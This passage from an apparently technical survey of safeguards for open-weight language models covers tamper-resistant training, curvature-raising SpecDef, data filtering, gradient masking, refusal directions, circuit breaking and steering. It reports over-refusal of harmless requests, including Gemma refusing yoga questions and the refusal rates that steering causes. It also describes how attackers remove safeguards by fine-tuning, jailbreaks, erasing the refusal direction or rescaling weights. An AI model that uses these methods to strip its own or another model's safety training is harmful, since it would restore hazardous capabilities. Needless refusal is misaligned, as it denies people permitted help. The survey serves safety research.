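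The other shortcut is to reuse each attack. A 64-step attack contains a 1-step attack, a 2-step attack and so on. Simulating every length separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps, while reusing a single 64-step attack takes 64. Even so, 750 rounds require 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, which Tamirisa and colleagues ran on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. They list the compute needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

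### TAR's results and their cost

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the protected models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, each run for 500 steps and repeated with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on WMDP and on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted subject. Lower accuracy on WMDP is safer, and guessing gives 25%. RMU is an unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP.

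| Subject | WMDP, no safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (mean) | RMU after attacks (mean) | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU looked about as good as TAR before the attacks and lost most of its effect afterwards, so the simulated attacks in TAR's training clearly helped. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so the mean overstates the protection. In biosecurity, 18 of the 26 attacks left the TAR model at 30% or below, but six brought it back above 50%. Two of those six used LoRA and reached 68% and 62%, close to the unprotected model's 70.5%. Two others used a lower learning rate than any of the simulated attacks.

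TAR's protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer thought to simulate. Earlier versions failed when an attacker mixed training on harmless and hazardous text. Adding a simulated attacker of this kind cut accuracy after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but developers can do this only before release.

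TAR substantially reduces ordinary ability, lowering general-knowledge accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average. Developers can reduce this loss by accepting weaker protection. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised the biosecurity model's general-knowledge accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised its accuracy on hazardous questions after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, as training on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and barely changed the biosecurity score. When TAR withstands an attack, however, the attacked model also loses much of its general ability. This doesn't matter to the defender if the user is malicious, but an honest user whose data happen to include some restricted material could end up with a broken model.

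TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge out of a model, which fits the distinction between capability and propensity. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. The jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary chat model. Before fine-tuning, they had succeeded more often against the TAR model (31.4%) than against the chat model (14.7%). After fine-tuning, the success rate against a model protected by representation noising was 74.5%, although that model was built on the older Llama 2.

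The claims for TAR also became weaker between versions. In the preprint, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, based on 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The published version claims hundreds. A group led by Xiangyu Qi had re-examined the method in the meantime and found two problems:

- The supposedly harmless training data contained a significant amount of restricted material, which left the models open to certain prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained the models, and the weakness disappeared.
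- Results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's data. A software library had been overriding the random seeds, so the original tests had used only data orders that had already occurred in training. With the fault corrected, protection was consistent for 500 steps and variable after that.

### Blocking all unauthorised fine-tuning

The methods so far need examples of the harm they are meant to prevent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, consider this unrealistic, because a developer can't foresee every use of a released model. They try to use pretraining to make a model resist fine-tuning in general.

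After a warm-up of 500 steps, the developer selects the 70% of weights with the largest gradients and trains only those. The other 30% stay at their random initial values but still take part in the computation. The developer then releases all the weights but keeps the list of trained ones (the mask) secret. Someone who fine-tunes the model without the mask also changes the untrained weights, and the trained weights had adapted to their exact values. Users who get the mask from the developer can fine-tune only the trained weights, which recovers part of the lost performance.

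The mask consistently but moderately reduced the gains from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues pretrained a model of 1.1 billion parameters with and without the mask, then fine-tuned every weight of both on a standard set of language tasks. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews rose from about 51% to 83% for the ordinary model and to 76% for the masked one. At judging whether a passage answers a question, the ordinary model reached 79% after fine-tuning and the masked one 64%. An attacker would get a worse model, but still a useful one. The method hinders harmless fine-tuning just as much, which removes one of the main reasons to publish weights.

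### Why curvature controls the speed of training

These methods all try to make harmful training slow or unproductive. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when this is possible. The theory starts from the premise that the curvature of the loss limits how fast a model can train.

Gradient descent moves the weights a short way down the slope of the loss, measures the slope again and repeats. If the slope changes quickly, a long step overshoots. A loss is L-smooth if moving the weights by a distance d never changes the gradient by more than L · d. A large L means sharp curvature, and the standard safe learning rate is 1/L.

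Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the point that training is heading for. Ordinary gradient descent is guaranteed to find a point where the gradient is no larger than ε within about

(L · D / ε)² steps.

For a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients comes within ε of the lowest loss in about

√(2L · D² / ε) steps.

Making L 10,000 times larger multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by 100. Both numbers are upper bounds on the steps needed, so a larger one doesn't prove that training takes longer, but a simple example shows how it can.

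Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the attacker's loss is (L·u² + v²)/2. The attacker wants to reduce v from 1 to 0.01. With L = 10, the safe learning rate is 0.1, each step multiplies v by 0.9, and the attacker needs 44 steps. With L = 10,000, the safe rate is 0.0001, each step multiplies v by 0.9999, and the attacker needs about 46,000 steps. If the attacker keeps the old rate of 0.1, each step multiplies u by −999, so any small error in u grows without bound. Increasing the curvature along u therefore slows learning along v, even though the curvature along v stays the same.

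Rosati and colleagues argue that L is the only useful quantity for a defender to change. The distance D is inherently small because a pretrained model is already close to being good at most tasks. A defender could also look for weights that trap the attacker at a high loss, as Deng and colleagues say they aim to do, but such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding some randomness to the training.

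### Raising curvature without changing the outputs

In the toy network y = b·a·x, the curvature of the loss is a² + b² once the network fits its data at x = 1. Weights of 2 and 3 give a curvature of 13, while weights of 600 and 0.01 produce the same outputs with a curvature of 360,000, so the safe learning rate falls from 1/13 to 1/360,000.

Rosati and colleagues do the same to large models with a method called spectral deformation, or SpecDef. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature of the loss has a lower bound, which rises with the largest singular value of a weight matrix. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor α, then adds a layer next to each matrix to cancel the change. The model computes the same function as before,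 apart from rounding errors, but its loss is far more sharply curved.

Because SpecDef involves no training, modifying ten layers of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model took under 15 seconds, whereas TAR used 48,000 simulated steps. With α set to one billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most about one percentage point.

To choose α, the developer finds the learning rate below which updates are too small to have an effect, often around 10⁻⁶ for language models. If the curvature makes training stable only below that rate, an attacker's training either does nothing or diverges. Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B after an unlearning method had reduced its WMDP biosecurity accuracy to about 20%. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought accuracy above 60% within roughly 25 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, every run at all five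 learning rates wrecked the model, which they define as doubling its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text). They also tested ten earlier defences, including TAR, and each one failed when the learning rate was varied.

SpecDef can backfire if α is too small, because larger gradients may speed up training before they disrupt it. When a model was fine-tuned on harmful conversations at the lowest learning rate tested, the attack took 293 steps without SpecDef. With SpecDef at α = 1,000, runs ended after 33 steps on average and their mean harmfulness score was slightly higher, although at least one of the three runs had damaged the model.

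SpecDef also blocks all further training, including harmless training. Rosati and colleagues hope that later work can limit the effect to particular kinds of data. Because SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged, it can only protect a safeguard that the model already has.

### What a knowledgeable attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues do not present SpecDef as secure. They distinguish security, which is protection against someone trying to defeat the safeguard, from safety, which assumes no such attacker. They prove that an attacker who understands the method can reduce the protected model's largest singular value from M to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times as large. If M is 1 million, doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100. If the defender squares M, to 1 trillion, the attacker only has to double k to get the same result.

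Rosati and colleagues tested the limit on a model of 360 million parameters that normally refuses harmful requests. SpecDef, applied to every layer, had already more than doubled the model's size. To undo the protection, the attacker had to enlarge the protected model by a factor of about 4 for α = 100,000, 6 for 1 million and 10 for 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 GB to 9.30 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That might put off a hobbyist with one graphics card and a much larger model, but Rosati and colleagues say it would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

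The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the network's other components, such as its activation functions, don't amplify signals much. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can provide unlimited curvature, so the limit applies to every method that slows training by raising curvature while preserving the outputs, not just to SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any open-weight safeguard that works by maximising the time harmful training takes. They report that methods which flatten the loss are even easier to defeat. The secret mask may be vulnerable too, since Wang and colleagues explain its effect by the curvature along the untrained weights.

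The theorem does not rule out several other kinds of protection. Rosati and colleagues suggest borrowing from conventional security: hardware that verifies what software is running, encryption that allows only chosen computations, and compiling models into a form that is hard to modify. Hardware verification would make an open-weight model less open, since it would run only on approved machines. The theorem also concerns only the speed of training. An attacker who restores that speed still has to find data for anything the model never learned.

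## The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training, unlearning and TAR all start from a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, or easily could have. The alternative is to keep the model from learning it, usually by removing the relevant text before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Someone who gets past such a model's refusals still can't get the dangerous knowledge from it. This approach limits only the model's capability. A model that never learned virology may be entirely willing to help with a bioweapon, but its advice will be poor.

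According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), most leading developers already do some filtering of their training data. The developers rarely say what they removed or whether it worked, so the best public evidence comes from models that researchers trained to test filtering.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter works as follows:

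1. A language model extracts technical terms from biology papers that experts have linked to biological threats. After a second check, 6,178 terms remain on a blocklist.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. Over 90% of documents pass at this point.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that score above a threshold.

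The full pipeline used less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model. The blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its terms include "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so it also removes a lot of ordinary medical text.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The weak filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on more text about other subjects. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, with and without extra training against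 perturbed activations.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the WMDP biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and three other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer options alone. They dropped those 405 questions and added a second test, in which they hid the options and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

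| Model | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Options hidden | General ability (mean of four tests) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. General ability hardly changed, and the weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. But there wasn't much knowledge to remove. The unfiltered model scores 43.0% on the same multiple-choice questions, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used model of similar size.

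### How much further training the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of paper the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, in two runs that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. The contrast was even clearer with harmless text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on biological threats unchanged. This is what one would expect if the filtered models really lack the knowledge, because text about other subjects can't supply it, though it can bring back an ability that was only hidden.

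Training for 10,000 steps takes little compute in absolute terms. All four runs together took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, but they expect data to be the bottleneck. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and a dataset of truly hazardous material might take more expertise to produce.

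Data filtering can be undone cheaply when the removed data are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, with sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering hurt the larger models more, but fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. The cost of fine-tuning rose with model size, from almost nothing for the smallest models to between $47 and $79 in GPU time for the most expensive case.

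Rathi and Radford also found that filtering has more effect on larger models. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a harmless document may contain a few relevant sentences. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Models trained on token-filtered data also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training. All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones.

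### Selective gradient masking

A filter is only as good as its labels, and a very capable model might learn a lot from the few documents that slip through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore let the model read the dangerous text but confine what it learns to weights they can delete. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), is a form of gradient routing, which controls which weights each training example can change:

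1. Reserve a small part of every block of the model. In the largest experiment this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units.
2. Label the training text as dangerous, safe or uncertain.
3. On dangerous text, run the whole model and compute the gradient for every weight, then set the gradient to zero for all weights outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights change.
4. On safe text, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
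5. On uncertain text, train all the weights as usual.
6. After training, set the reserved weights to zero for good.

If the labels miss a dangerous document, a filter leaves it in the training data and the model learns from it in full. SGTM treats the document as uncertain and lets it change any weight, but by then the reserved weights already specialise in the subject. They respond strongly to the document, so they receive a large share of the update and specialise further. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients with the masking turned off. Relative to the size of the weights, text on the target subject produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others.

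They measured the benefit in a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the dangerous subject. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as a normally trained model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% of the missed text had leaked into the remaining weights, compared with all of it if a filter had been used. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

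A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The weak filter here removed only articles classified as biology, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 5% of the compute, and a negative penalty means the model did better than ordinary training.

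| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter. It retained less general knowledge than the filters did, because filtering frees compute for training on other text. Relearning the biology took seven times as many steps as after the unlearning method RMU, where it took 50, but no more than after strict filtering. SGTM therefore offers a better trade-off than filtering when labels are poor, but there is little evidence that it is more resistant to attack. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because models this small can't answer WMDP questions meaningfully.

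The knowledge stays in the model until it is deleted in the last step, so a developer could also keep the complete version for vetted users. With the standard settings, however, that version is already bad at biology, with an 85% penalty before deletion. Looser masking cut the penalty before deletion to 30% and still left an 88% penalty after it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules, so that one model can have several sets of capabilities.

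### Does missing information guarantee slow relearning?

The case for filtering assumes that a model without the information will take a long time to acquire it. Rosati, whose group developed SpecDef, attacks this assumption with Carbo and other colleagues in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They ask whether the amount of harmful information in a released model can ever guarantee a minimum number of fine-tuning steps.

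Let H be a set of harmful documents drawn at random and Θ the weights that training produces. The mutual information I(H; Θ) measures how much the weights reveal about which documents were drawn. It is zero if the filter removes all of H and everything else in training is independent of H. A guarantee would be a function B such that an attacker always needs at least B(I(H; Θ)) steps. The theorem is that B(0) can't exceed 1 if the guarantee has to cover every model, including very simple ones.

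A model whose outputs reveal nothing about the correct answers can still learn to give them in a single step of fine-tuning. For example, take a model that computes a·x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is x itself. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it always outputs 0. An attacker who fine-tunes it on the correct answers has a loss of (a − 1)²/2, which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model then always answers correctly. The example therefore rules out a guarantee based on what the outputs reveal. It also rules out one based on how much the model's activations reveal about the correct answers, which unlearning is meant to reduce to zero.

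The problem is more general, because rescaling the weights, as in the toy network y = b·a·x, changes how fast a model learns without changing its outputs or the information it holds. Any guarantee based on information alone must therefore hold for the fastest-learning version an attacker can reach. In a transformer, the attacker can multiply the query weights in each attention head by a number α and divide the key weights by α. The outputs stay the same because they depend on these weights only through their products. Under plain gradient descent, this effectively divides the learning rate of the query weights by α² and multiplies that of the key weights by α².

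Rosati and colleagues trained the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* on 1,173 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, three times each. They then tested the models on 100 other questions.

| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
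| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling the filtered model made it learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one, and a different rescaling made the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the filtered one. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is absent, and a developer who reports it should also test rescaled versions of the model.

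In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and call the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* an artefact of how the weights are scaled. Their experiment doesn't establish that. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one, although with only 100 questions a gap of that size could be chance. They also didn't run the unfiltered model with α = 8, which might have made it faster too. They trained the models on quiz questions, including those that a model can answer from the options alone, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers for up to 10,000 steps. The formula for the effect of rescaling holds for plain gradient descent, but other training methods need their own analysis.

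The theorem supports the narrower claim in the paper's discussion, that information content alone can't certify resistance. The discussion also says that filtering may still be useful. The theorem counts the steps an attacker needs once they have the data, so it doesn't address the argument that the data are hard to get. In the example, the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. But if a fact, such as which mutation makes a particular virus more infectious, is in neither the model nor the prompt and the model can't infer it, the attacker has to supply it, however fast the model learns.

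A developer who also wants the model to relearn the filtered subject slowly has to train for that. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can use the text that a filter would discard to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding deliberately false biology papers to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on biological threats.

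### Deception, hacking and other harms without a subject to remove

Filtering suits harms that depend on precise facts found in a small part of the training data. It doesn't suit deception, because a model can learn from novels, history and news how people form false beliefs, and it needs much the same knowledge to explain a misunderstanding or teach a class. Fraud likewise requires little more than fluent, persuasive writing, and a filter that removed these abilities would not leave a useful model.

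Experiments on toxic text support the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered model, and prompts containing examples of compliance worked much better against it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may need to have seen some bad behaviour to avoid it, whereas it doesn't need to know how to enhance a virus to refuse to help with that.

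In some technical subjects, dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit skills such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. They also cite evidence that filtering failed for narrower scientific topics and for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Models can sometimes infer a general fact from clues scattered across documents, so they may still learn dangerous information even when each document passes the filter.

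Gradient routing may address some unwanted behaviour that filtering can't. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it during reinforcement learning. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, training changes only a removable set of weights. The method still depends on the detector, and successful deception is by definition hard to detect.

### What search tools do to the value of filtering

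A model doesn't need to remember a fact it can read in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and, with each one, gave the models a paper abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the same weakness in models with online search tools, and Shilov and colleagues expect it to affect SGTM too.

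This is a serious limit because much of what a filter removes comes from the public web, where a model with a search tool may find it without any fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the material directly, so the model adds little. Their reply is reasonable if the hard part is finding a fact, but less convincing if it is understanding a technical paper and combining it with others, which a filtered model with strong general abilities could still do.

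Filtered models with circuit breaking added failed to answer many of the questions even when given the abstract, and they resisted prompts containing worked examples better than models with filtering alone. But every combination of safeguards failed when O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts.

A company that hosts its model can benefit from the same property. It can train the model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it has vetted.

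## The case for activations: acting on internal representations

Someone who wants bomb instructions can ask in English or Zulu, as a short story or as a chemistry exercise, and no developer can list every version. The case for acting on activations is that all these prompts must trigger much the same computation for the model to write the instructions. A safeguard that acts on this computation should therefore work against prompts that nobody foresaw. In arguing for circuit breaking, Zou and colleagues reason that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on which attack elicited it, so a developer needs examples of harmful answers but not of attacks.

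A developer could also use a model's ability to detect harm late in an answer, where training on outputs may not have taught the model to act on what it detects.

The argument depends on whether different prompts really do lead to one process. Researchers have studied this most closely for refusal.

### The refusal direction

The activations for one token at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, which specifies a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the points for harmful and harmless prompts. They ran each chat model on 128 prompts of each kind, averaged the activations within each group and took the difference:

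r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

This gives one candidate at each layer for each of several token positions at the end of the prompt. They tested the candidates on other prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

Suppose a model has only two numbers at some layer, and four prompts produce these activations:

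| Prompt | Activation | Position along the refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful 1 | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Harmful 2 | (6, 4) | 6.8 |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Harmless 2 | (3, 0) | 1.8 |

The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The position of an activation (h₁, h₂) along this direction is 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. Adding r to the first harmless activation moves it to (4, 6), which was the activation of the first harmful prompt, so the later layers process the two prompts alike.

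Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they studied, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests. The result supports the idea of a common process, but it also means that refusal training left the safeguard dependent on a single direction, which someone with the weights could remove.

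Later work on refusal further supports the common process. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the refusal direction carries over between the languages in which a model has had safety training. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces how adding a refusal vector changes the outputs of models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. About 10% of the connections between a model's components, counting from the layer where the vector is added, were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. In the two smaller models, vectors found by three different methods pointed in rather different directions but worked through largely the same connections.

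Refusal involves more than a single direction, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do, and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them still gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) attributes the concentration of refusal in a few dimensions to the training data. Training on more varied refusals can spread refusal over more dimensions, which makes erasing one direction less effective.

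There is also evidence that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A safeguard that acts on the representation of harmfulness could then keep working after an attack has suppressed refusal, which is the aim of circuit breaking.

### How circuit breaking works

Circuit breaking needs two data sets. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to write harmful text in the form of short requests with answers. If the model to be protected already refuses such requests, they delete the request and keep the answer, because they want the activations that occur when the model produces harmful text. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change: ordinary conversations, harmless prompts that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, some correct refusals.

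Training compares the frozen original model with a copy that has small trainable LoRA matrices. Both read the same text, which gives activations h_orig and h_new. On harmful text, the copy minimises the rerouting loss

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_orig, h_new)),

where cos is the cosine similarity, the product h_orig · h_new divided by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose h_orig is (8, 6). At the start h_new is the same and the loss is 1. If training moves h_new to (6, 8), the loss is 0.96, and at (6, −8) it is 0. Past a right angle the cosine is negative, but the maximum keeps the loss at 0, so training has no reason to push any further.

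On the retain set, the copy minimises the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h_orig − h_new‖.

This loss is stricter than the cosine. Lengthening (8, 6) to (8.8, 6.6) leaves the cosine at 1 but gives a retain loss of 1.

The total loss is c_s · L_reroute + c_r · L_retain, and the two weights change during training. At step t of T,

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T.

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weight on rerouting fell from about 10 to 5 while the weight on retaining rose from almost 0 to 5. Training starts by mainly disrupting the harmful activations and ends by giving equal weight to preserving the harmless ones. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

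The LoRA matrices store the learned change, so the model needs no separate monitor for harmful text at run time. When the model starts to produce harmful text, its activations shift to states that are useless for continuing it, and the output usually becomes incoherent.

### The 2024 results and later evaluations

Zou and colleagues tested the method on two chat models against nine kinds of attack that they had not used in training. The first two rows of the table give the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

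| | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over nine attacks and plain requests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Opening of a harmful answer already in place | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Refusals of 500 non-toxic user requests | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

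The second row shows the method's main advantage over ordinary refusal training, which mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In the last row, Llama's refusals of non-toxic requests almost tripled, a drawback that the usual tests of ability did not detect. The rate was still below the 20.6% that Zou and colleagues measured for Claude 3 Opus.

The method generalised less well across categories of harm than across attacks. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories, each model resisted its own category best, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime protected less against the others than training on a broad one. Developers therefore still have to specify the harms to train against, though they may not need to list the attacks.

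*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), an independent re-evaluation published a month after the original paper, concluded that those figures might overstate robustness. Researchers have since shown that attacks designed specifically against activation-based defences, including circuit breaking, can defeat them. The original results are therefore evidence of resistance only to attacks that didn't take the defence into account. In open-weight models, these defences are also vulnerable to fine-tuning.

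### RMU and latent adversarial training

The unlearning method RMU also changes activations on hazardous text and preserves them elsewhere. But its loss gives the hazardous activations a destination:

L_RMU = ‖h_new − c · u‖²,

where u is a random direction chosen once and c is a large constant. Circuit breaking only requires the activations to leave their original direction, and any direction at right angles will do. RMU needs careful tuning of c, and when Zou and colleagues tried its loss in place of their own, training failed to converge.

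Latent adversarial training doesn't specify where activations should go at all. It looks for the small change δ to the activations that makes the model behave worst, then trains the weights θ so that the model behaves well despite the change:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ, h + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is an ordinary loss on outputs, such as the loss for producing a refusal, and ε limits the size of the change. The constraint is thus on behaviour, although the simulated attack changes the activations. TAR is similar, but its simulated attacker changes the weights.

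### Steering and its costs

The formula for steering is

h ← h + α · s,

where s is the steering vector, often the refusal direction, and α sets the strength and sign. A developer can adjust α or switch steering off at any time, without training.

Steering can be fairly selective. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tested it on Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese open-weight model that refuses or evades many questions about Chinese politics. The steering vectors removed almost all of this behaviour, while the model still refused harmful requests and scored close to its original level on general benchmarks. This required small changes at several layers, and the paper found that the refusal signal was spread over many dimensions.

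The drawback is that adding a constant vector moves every prompt. Suppose the model in the two-dimensional example refuses when the position along the refusal direction exceeds 4.5, and a jailbreak puts a harmful request at 3, so the model answers it. Adding half of r moves every prompt by 2.5. The jailbreak is now at 5.5 and the model refuses it, but the first harmless prompt has moved from 2.2 to 4.7, so the model refuses that too.

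The obvious remedy is to steer only when a probe detects a harmful request:

h ← h + g(h) · α · s,

where g(h) is 1 if the probe's score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The probe can't simply measure the position along the refusal direction, because the jailbreak has already lowered it. It has to pick up something the jailbreak leaves in place, such as the harmfulness of the request. And if the probe wrongly flags a harmless request, the model will probably refuse it.

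In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours, five that kept the prompt's structure and five that kept its most alarming words. They then tried four kinds of steering. The table shows the results averaged over the four models; MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

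| Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.4% | 1.6% | – |
| Same vector on every prompt (AST) | 90.3% | 48.5% | −16.5 |
| Only when activations match a pattern (CAST) | 72.5% | 19.7% | −1.3 |
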